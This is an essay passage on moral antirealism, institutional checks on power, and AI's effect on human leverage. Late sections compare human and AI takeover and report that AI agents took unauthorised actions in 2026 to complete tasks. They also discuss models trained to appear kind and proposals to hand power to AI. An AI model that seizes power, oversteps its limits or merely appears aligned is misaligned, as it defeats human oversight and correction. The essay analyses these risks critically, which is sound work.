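Antirealists deny that there are such facts. On the simplest version, to call something good is just to say that you prefer it, so other people will converge on the good only if they come to share your present preferences, which they have no particular reason to do. If good means what you *would* prefer after ideal reflection, agreement is possible, but people would have to agree on many separate questions, such as what makes a life go well, which experiences are best, how to trade one good against another, and even how to reflect. If there were ten such questions, and two people had an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each, they would agree on all ten about 11% of the time. Real answers are not independent, and some disagreements matter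 little, as Bob's case shows, but two people can still agree about a great deal and want different futures.

In a 2026 exchange published as *Dialogue*, the AI researcher known as davidad argued that there is a single natural concept of goodness, and that recent language models have largely grasped it, although they don't reliably act on it. His opponent replied that neither people nor machines have found such a concept, and that human moral intuitions fail badly outside familiar situations. Davidad said that talking to the models had restored his confidence over the past year. These conversations are fairly weak evidence, because the models learned from human writing and adapt to whoever is talking to them. Their agreement with him, or with one another, doesn't show that people or machines with a different history would reach the same view.

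### The consistent Caligula

Several philosophers have tried to develop a middle position in which value depends on people's desires, but not on whatever they happen to want now. Their theories have different implications for a cruel person who would stay cruel however clearly he thought.

David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. By valuing something he meant wanting to want it, so an addict who wishes he didn't crave heroin doesn't value heroin. Lewis allowed that people might still differ in what they would be disposed to value, in which case "we" means only the speaker and people with the same dispositions. On this theory, a cruel man who fully imagines his victim's pain and still wants to want it has different values from ours. Benson-Tilsen hopes that knowing other people better will make a ruler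 kinder, but a sadist may enjoy his victim's pain more because he knows exactly what it is like.

Smith made the more ambitious claim that you have reason to do what a fully rational version of yourself would want you to do, and that all fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances. On this view, the cruel man must have made a mistake somewhere. But Smith accepted that if fully rational people turned out not to agree, there would be no moral facts of the kind he described, and the cruel man would have made no mistake.

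In a 2009 paper, Sharon Street discussed an "ideally coherent Caligula", a character the philosopher Allan Gibbard invented and named after the Roman emperor. This Caligula wants above all to make others suffer, even though he has no false beliefs or conflicting desires. Street argues that, given what he values, he has good reason to torture people. She thinks this sounds outrageous partly because we picture an ordinary human tyrant, whereas someone really like this would be as strange as a visitor from another planet. Other people would still have every reason to stop him.

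In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and had grown closer to the people they wished to be, and then act where their wishes agreed. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. A lone Caligula couldn't do much harm under this scheme, because hardly anyone would share his wishes, but he could if the AI extrapolated only his wishes.

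Perhaps no real tyrant is a Caligula. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that people exaggerate how terrible a world built on the Russian president's extrapolated wishes would be, because they readily believe the worst of political enemies and assume that someone bad in some ways is bad in every way. This seems right as a warning. Most cruel rulers have loved somebody, and few want suffering for its own sake.

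But a person with a mixed character can become consistent in more than one way. Mencius urged a king who had pitied an ox to extend that pity to his people. The king could also have become consistent by deciding that it was silly to pity the ox. Thinking more clearly would make him aware of the conflict but wouldn't settle how to resolve it, and his choice may depend on who is advising him.

In *Response to nostalgebraist*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes cheerfully accepts the antirealist conclusion. He writes that he would value pain and suffering if he had been born a sadistic sociopath. Since he wasn't, he opposes pain and suffering, and he wants to stop sadists from getting their way even though he has no argument that would persuade them. He says that trying to talk sociopaths into kindness mostly teaches them to manipulate people better.

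There is some evidence for this, though it is old and messy. In 1992 Marnie Rice, Grant Harris and Catherine Cormier studied men who had been in an intensive group therapy programme at a secure hospital in Ontario. Those with psychopathy later committed more violence than similar men who had gone to prison instead, while the other patients committed less. The programme was coercive and bizarre, and included LSD and nude encounter sessions, so we can infer little from it about what patient teaching over centuries might achieve. Byrnes notes that appeals to self-interest, such as the wish to stay out of prison, seem to make some sociopaths less destructive, but a ruler nobody can remove would have no reason to fear prison.

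### Values that resist reflection

Most people are neither extremely good nor extremely cruel, and given enough time they might change in almost any direction. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, the researcher David Althaus argues that malevolent people and ideological fanatics are especially unlikely to become kinder. Selfishness worries him less because he thinks most people care a little about the welfare of others, and that technology could let them act on that concern while giving up much less.

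Fanatics often treat doubt as a sin and critics as enemies, so a fanatic with unlimited time to reflect might use it to guard against changing his mind. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who now works on AI, similarly said in an interview that Althaus quotes that some people will want an AI that promotes their religion, not one that helps them question it.

Many fanatics have given up false beliefs once the evidence against them was overwhelming. Most Germans who had supported Hitler, for example, eventually accepted democracy, but only after losing a war and living under occupation. A fanatic who had won would face no such pressure. Althaus finds it plausible that some believers would regard losing their faith as the greatest possible evil, and would use advanced AI to make the world fit their beliefs instead.

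Some of these beliefs imply that people should suffer. Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed in heaven will see the punishment of the damned and rejoice. In a pilot survey, Althaus found that 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners. Many of them would presumably recoil from actually doing so, but a ruler with advanced technology could create a hell with the help of only a few people. Althaus thinks there is perhaps more than a 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a substantial part of the universe and cause astronomical suffering there without end.

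Some malevolent people dislike their own urges and would get rid of them if they could, and a long life with better medicine might let them. Others think their cruelty is fine and empathy is a weakness, so they would use the same medicine to remove any empathy they had. Althaus doesn't know how many people are in each group.

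## Institutions, and who should control the future

If a cruel ruler might use a long life to become crueller, it seems wiser to design institutions so that nobody has to rely on a ruler's kindness. Much of modern political thought takes this approach, treating practical goodness as enough provided that institutions maintain the conditions that support it.

### A constitution for knaves

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that whoever designs a government should suppose every man to be a knave who cares only about his private interest. The designer should then divide power so that each man serves the public by pursuing that interest. Otherwise, Hume argued, people's only protection is their rulers' goodwill, which is no protection at all. The American founder Alexander Hamilton later borrowed Hume's wording of the maxim.

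Hume found it strange that the maxim "every man must be supposed a knave" could be true in politics but false in fact. Part of his explanation was that men behave worse in public life than in private. A man who harms outsiders for the sake of his party can count on his friends' approval, and he soon learns to ignore other people's complaints. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if self-interest moves most of the members, the whole body acts as if it had no honest ones. In an assembly of 101 members who each have an independent 40% chance of being honest, the honest members will be in the majority only about 2% of the time, compared with about 98% if each member's chance is 60%.

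Kant went further in *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* (1795), claiming that even "a race of devils" could organise a state if they were intelligent. Each devil needs laws to survive but secretly wants to exempt himself from them. A good constitution sets their selfish wishes against one another, so that in public they behave as if they had none. A man can thus be a good citizen without being a good person, which is nearly what practical goodness means here. Kant also thought that people become morally better only under a good constitution, so it would be a mistake to wait for better people before writing one.

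James Madison explained how this might work in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), one of the essays defending the proposed American constitution. He argued that each branch of government should have the means to resist the others, and its officials should have personal motives to do so. A president who enjoys his powers will veto a bill that takes them away, whether or not he cares about liberty. But Madison considered such devices auxiliary to the main control on a government, which was its dependence on the people. In No. 55, he wrote that republican government presupposes good qualities in people to a higher degree than any other form of government.

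Hume's example supports Madison on this last point. The House of Commons controlled taxation, so by Hume's reasoning it could have stripped the king of his remaining powers one at a time. He thought it held back mainly because the Crown could hand out offices, which gave many members a private interest in keeping the Crown strong. But he added that the Crown also had help from "the honest and disinterested part of the house", so even his constitution for knaves relied partly on honest members.

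### When a fine becomes a price

Rules designed for knaves may also make people more knavish. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents often arrived late, so a teacher had to stay with the children. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parent came more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. Lateness roughly doubled at these centres over the next few weeks but hardly changed at the other four. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, and parents kept arriving late about as often as they had while it was in force.

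To see how this could happen, suppose a parent values some extra time at 15 shekels, and her guilt about keeping the teacher waiting weighs as much as losing 20. She comes on time. If her guilt stayed the same, a fine of 10 would give her even more reason to be punctual. But she may now feel that she is buying the teacher's time, and her guilt might drop to 2. The fine and the guilt then add up to only 12, so she comes late. When the centre drops the fine, only the guilt of 2 remains, and she still comes late. A fine of 50 would have kept her punctual without any guilt, but most institutions can't make every decent act that profitable.

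Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested another explanation. Parents may once have worried that the centre would do something drastic about lateness, such as refusing to keep the child. They then concluded from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. If so, the fine changed what they expected, not how much they cared, and the experiment is weak evidence about morality. It also involved only ten centres in one city.

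The economist Samuel Bowles draws on many more experiments in *The Moral Economy* (2016). He argues that incentives tend to weaken moral motives when they lead people to think that whoever imposed them is greedy or distrustful, to see the situation as a market where selfishness is acceptable, or to feel that someone is trying to control them. In one of his examples, the Boston fire department replaced unlimited sick leave with a 15-day limit in late 2001 and threatened to dock the pay of anyone who exceeded it. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick over Christmas and New Year as in the previous year.

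Incentives don't always do this. When Ireland introduced a small tax on plastic bags in 2002, along with a publicity campaign about litter, bag use fell by more than 90%. Students in the public-goods games contributed more when fellow players could fine them, perhaps because the fines plainly expressed disapproval and earned the punisher nothing. Bowles therefore wants lawmakers to keep incentives but design them for people who have moral motives worth preserving. He thinks Hume's maxim is poor advice because it ignores those motives.

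This is a good objection to small fines, but it is weaker against Madison's checks, because a president cannot break the law by paying a court that can overrule him. Kant may even be right that good institutions improve people. That would fit the finding that antisocial punishment is less common where people have more faith in the rule of law, though the causation could also run the other way. But if institutions slowly weaken people's good motives, nobody may notice for a long time, because behaviour will stay good until the institutions fail.

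### What the powerful need from everyone else

Kant's devils need laws to survive. A devil who could defend and feed himself alone would have no reason to accept a constitution, so Kant's argument doesn't cover him. Madison's main control on government, dependence on the people, likewise works only if officials have something to lose when people withdraw their support.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that governments' reliance on citizens to work, pay taxes and fight may have done even more than elections to keep states responsive to them. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian ruler needs police officers, who can refuse orders, and she can't antagonise the part of the population she recruits them from too badly.

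A ruler who cares about nobody may therefore still pay for clinics and schools. Say they cost her 100 per citizen and raise what each citizen produces by 400. If she taxes output at 30%, she gets back 120 and makes 20. If machines later do most of the work, and the same spending raises each citizen's output by only 50, she gets back 15 and loses 85. She will then keep the clinics and schools open only if she wants her citizens to be well or still has some reason to fear them. The motive doesn't have to be strong, since a very rich ruler might hardly notice losing 85 per citizen.

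States that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross analysed data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a large security force. Some evidence suggests that taxes also affect how citizens behave. In an Indonesian experiment that Laura Paler reported in 2013, people prompted by a campaign to think about the taxes they paid were more willing to monitor their local government than people who thought about its windfall revenue.

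Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. They followed the same countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appears only from about the late 1970s, after many governments had taken control of their oil from foreign companies. That is plausible, since a ruler can't rely on oil money instead of her citizens while a foreign company keeps most of it. But it also means the evidence covers only a few decades.

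Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so oil rents seem at most to make it easier for existing rulers to stay in power. The rulers of the Gulf monarchies tax their citizens very little and have often given them free health care and public jobs, but they treat the migrants who do most of the work much less generously. Workers evidently get little protection from being needed if their employers can easily replace them. The rulers' generosity to citizens may be meant to buy their loyalty, in which case these states still depend on their citizens, though more for obedience than for taxes.

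### If AI ends the need

Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could end institutions' need for people's work and cooperation. If machines did most of the work, states could fund themselves by taxing what the machines produced. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace police and soldiers who might disobey, and could stop a protest before it grew. Companies would need fewer workers, and people without wages would also lose influence as customers. About 60% of US national income has long gone to labour, so this would be an enormous change.

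This could happen without any AI system rebelling. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions might lose to one that didn't, and a country that relied on human soldiers might lose to one that used machines. Kulveit and his co-authors also doubt that governments, markets and culture would keep one another in check. A government might try to protect human jobs, but companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of the profits on lobbying against those protections. People might stay rich while losing influence, or in the worst case might no longer be able to afford land, energy and food. The paper concludes that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

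*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while the police still needed human officers, one of the old restraints would survive. The argument may also overstate how far people are treated well because they are needed. Small children and severely disabled people can't strike, fight or pay taxes, yet many societies spend a great deal on looking after them. Their relatives' votes explain some of this spending, but much of the rest probably comes from care. If everybody became economically useless, their treatment would depend largely on whether whoever held power cared about people in general as most of us care about children.

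Another hope is that people with very different values can agree to leave each other alone. In an essay on how to treat others whose values we don't share, Carlsmith imagines a community of kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to make paperclips. They work hard, trade honestly and gradually come to own most of the world without ever trespassing on anyone else's property. He thinks it would be a terrible waste if they turned nearly all the universe's resources into paperclips, but quite different from killing people to get the metal. Liberal societies have norms for living with neighbours whose values seem strange, and he thinks we should extend those norms to AI systems that also respect them.

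Carlsmith acknowledges that many of the practical benefits of these norms arise between parties of roughly comparable power. A much stronger party that respects a weaker one's boundaries does so mainly because it wants to. These norms might also permit a bleak future in which joy and love disappear, without anybody breaking a law, because nobody with power cares about them.

### One ruler, a few, many or machines

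Institutions that rely on mutual need may therefore fail just when the biggest decisions are being made. How bad that would be depends on who holds power and what people are like. The table gives a rough judgement for each combination. "Mixed" means people differ a good deal and most have both kind and selfish motives. This view seems closest to the evidence.

| Who decides | If people are robustly good | If they are good only under supporting conditions | If they are mixed |
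|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler nobody can remove | Probably good, but nobody can correct her mistakes | Bad for anyone she doesn't need | A gamble on one character, with worse odds if she fought for the position |
| A small group | Good, with some correction of mistakes | Good for the members, bad for outsiders | Depends on whether a member cares about outsiders and has enough influence |
| Many people with comparable power | Good, though perhaps slow to act | Tolerable while they need one another | Fairly good for those with power, uncertain for animals and others without it |
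| AI systems | Good if the builders know how to give them good values | Likely to serve whoever builds them | Depends on the builders and on whether the systems' good behaviour is robust |

Only the first column gives much reason to be relaxed about having a single ruler. Hume noticed that the same royal powers could be too great in one king's hands and too small in another's, because kings differ so much in ambition and ability. He expected large assemblies to vary much less. Spreading power gives up the chance of an exceptionally wise ruler but makes an exceptionally cruel one less dangerous. We could lose nearly everything by concentrating power if people aren't robustly good, and we would lose rather little by sharing it if they are.

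Rule by a small group is safer than rule by one person for the group's members, who can threaten to leave or unite against a bully, but it may be hardly any safer for everyone else. If ten people share control of all the machines, each has reason to treat the other nine well. Hume's point about parties suggests that each will also find it easier to harm outsiders if the others approve.

Sharing power has drawbacks too. Many independent owners might compete until they reached a world none of them wanted. A majority can also be cruel to a minority, or indifferent to beings who can't vote.

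### How a minority could buy a better world

If many people share power, it may not matter that few of them care about what is good overall. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that those few could get much of what they want by trading. They compare this to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He might acquire most of them while owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because the coins' owners would rather have his money.

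Suppose 98% of all resources belong to people who don't care whether the digital minds that work for them suffer, and treating those minds decently would cost 1% of what these owners have, or 0.98% of all resources. A minority who owned the other 2% could pay for this and still have about half their wealth left. Similarly, most people might want a pleasant life in our own galaxy and have little interest in distant ones. They could keep the Milky Way and let a small group fill the other galaxies with as much happiness as possible, so that each side got nearly everything it wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could make such deals easier by finding them and by making contracts that nobody can break.

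Trade works less well between people with unlimited wants. If everyone with power always wants more galaxies, nobody will sell one cheaply. Similar values can make this worse. Two groups who each want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Many selfish people will also develop unlimited wants once they are rich enough to satisfy their other wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with unlimited wants as in the general population.

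Concentrated power would also make it less likely that anyone with power cares about the good in the relevant way. If one person in a hundred does, a ruler chosen at random has a 1% chance of being one of them. A random group of ten has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a random group of 300 has about a 95% chance. Voting can also be an obstacle, since a majority might ban something it has no use for, even if a minority would have given up a great deal for it.

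Threats are a more serious problem. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could offer to stop mistreating hers if he pays her, which is a trade. But she could also breed animals she would not otherwise want and threaten to torture them unless he hands over his land. Whether or not he gives in, Bob would consider the world better if Alice had never existed. People who care most about others are the easiest to blackmail and probably the least willing to blackmail anyone else, so they might lose most of their wealth even if nobody carried out a threat.

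If people carry out even a few threats, the harm could cancel much of the good in the future. Imagine that 99% of all resources go to making good lives, that 1% go to carrying out threats, and that each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent on good lives does good. The total is 99 − 100, slightly worse than nothing. The 100-to-1 ratio is invented, and people who give suffering less weight will get a better result. A law against threats would help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that everyone would accept one or that it would last. They still think trade is the most likely way for the future to achieve most of its possible value, as long as power stays fairly widely spread.

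### A human usurper or a machine

Someone might seize power before any such bargain. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI system that takes over by itself. Davidson leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad, although he calls his essay a rough research note.

Davidson first claims that today's AI models are nicer, more patient, more honest and less selfish than people. He thinks this is because evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, as ordinary life often does. Developers can instead repeatedly reward a model for kindness and monitor it far more closely than any parent can watch a child. He also thinks an AI, even one with strange values, is less likely than a person to be vengeful or sadistic. An AI able to take over would presumably also be clever enough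 to avoid some catastrophic mistakes that a person might make, though a person could avoid them too by taking the AI's advice.

But the right comparison is between an AI that has seized power and a person who has, not between the average AI and the average person. Davidson thinks that people who would seize power are more likely than average to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, in line with the worry about who seeks office. An AI that took over would likewise be one whose training had gone badly wrong.

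Whether a human or an AI takeover would be worse depends on how widely values vary within each group and on what leads its members to seize power. The table below uses invented scores, with higher scores meaning better values. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 but vary three times as much.

| Average score | AI systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 0 |
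| Those who seize power, if everyone scoring below −2 does so | −3.6 | −2.4 |
| Those who seize power, if disregard for rules decides it | 0.1 | −1.9 |

In the second row, AI does worse despite its higher average, because its values vary more widely and the worst are much worse. Davidson thinks this row is misleading, because an AI with fairly good aims could still seize power to achieve them if it lacked respect for law and people's rights. The third row therefore selects the 16% of AI systems and 2% of people with the least respect, the same proportions as in the second row. It assumes that respect is only weakly correlated with good values in AI (0.2) but strongly correlated in people (0.8). Under those assumptions, the human usurper is worse. Nobody knows the real correlations, so the argument shows mainly that either answer is possible.

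A human ruler does have one advantage over an AI system, because almost any human would want some other people to exist, while an AI might have aims for which people were useless. Davidson doubts that its aims would be so alien, since he thinks people and machines divide the world into similar concepts and developers will try hard to instil good aims. Yet a system can understand kindness without aiming to be kind. He also admits that a human tyrant might behave better once secure and rich, because many cruel people are cruel in order to get something.

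The weakest part of Davidson's case is his claim that models are already kinder. As he says, training has rewarded them for *appearing* nice and helpful. If someone had watched Nora all day for thirty years and paid her whenever she was honest, her record would be spotless, but we couldn't tell from it what she wanted. Davidson also warns that more and more training will consist of automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward a system for getting the job done. Such training may produce persistence and efficiency more than kindness.

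During 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that their agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had taken unauthorised actions. These incidents don't prove that the systems are less kind than people, and they show no wish to hurt anyone, since an agent may break a rule merely to finish its task, as employees sometimes do. But good manners in conversation now look like weaker evidence of how a system will act when it has a goal and a way around its restrictions. The incidents also bear on respect for limits, the trait that Davidson thinks largely determines whether an AI would try to take over at all. At a minimum, his premise needs to cover how models act as well as how they talk.

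### Handing over on purpose

Some people hope to give AI power deliberately. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger and visiting scholar at Forethought, argues in a guest post there, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), that AI systems should eventually make most important decisions. These systems should reflect on moral questions and change their views for good reasons, since locking in present values might preserve our worst mistakes. Nearly every past society accepted practices that now seem monstrous, so it would be odd if ours were the exception.

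He guesses that a world run on a fair compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible one, and that a world nobody deliberately guided towards the good would have less than a tenth of that, or under 1% of the maximum. He expects people who stay in charge to produce the unguided kind, because they seldom act on moral conclusions they find strange or inconvenient. For example, an adviser would probably fail to persuade them to take wild animal suffering seriously.

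The transfer would come only after the systems were much more intelligent than people, good at philosophy, consistent in what they wanted and open to revising it. They should also have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company. There should be strong evidence that they weren't hiding other motives, for example a record of behaving well in important situations where they could have misbehaved. This last condition is a version of the test posed by Glaucon's ring. Researchers can give a system many opportunities to do wrong unseen, but they can't test it by giving it control of the whole world, because they couldn't take that control back if it failed.

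One objection is that the transfer would take away people's right to govern themselves. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most minds in the future may be digital, so keeping power in human hands would disenfranchise far more beings. Power could pass gradually as AI systems gained political rights, much as each generation hands over to the next. People could also keep the solar system and let AI decide what happens in the rest of the universe. This might satisfy those who care mainly about life near home, but it wouldn't help people horrified by what the AI did elsewhere.

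He rejects leaving people in charge with AI as an adviser, comparing it to giving a beginner a veto over a chess champion's moves, which would only make the champion play worse. But in chess everyone agrees on what counts as winning. If a moral adviser recommends something that appals us, it may understand morality better than we do, or its training may have gone slightly wrong. Philosophers could test how well it argues, but a skilled arguer can defend a bad conclusion. A veto would at least let people wait and find out more.

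He would like an early transfer to be reversible, with a legal process for people to take power back. That process would work only if the AI systems chose to respect it or still needed something from people, so it raises the same doubt as a human ruler's promise to step down. To stop one company or government from building an AI to serve its own interests, he proposes that several leading developers' systems should have to agree before they receive power. This resembles Madison's checks, but Madison expected officials to oppose one another because their interests conflicted. AI systems that learned from similar human writing might agree because they had all made the same mistake.
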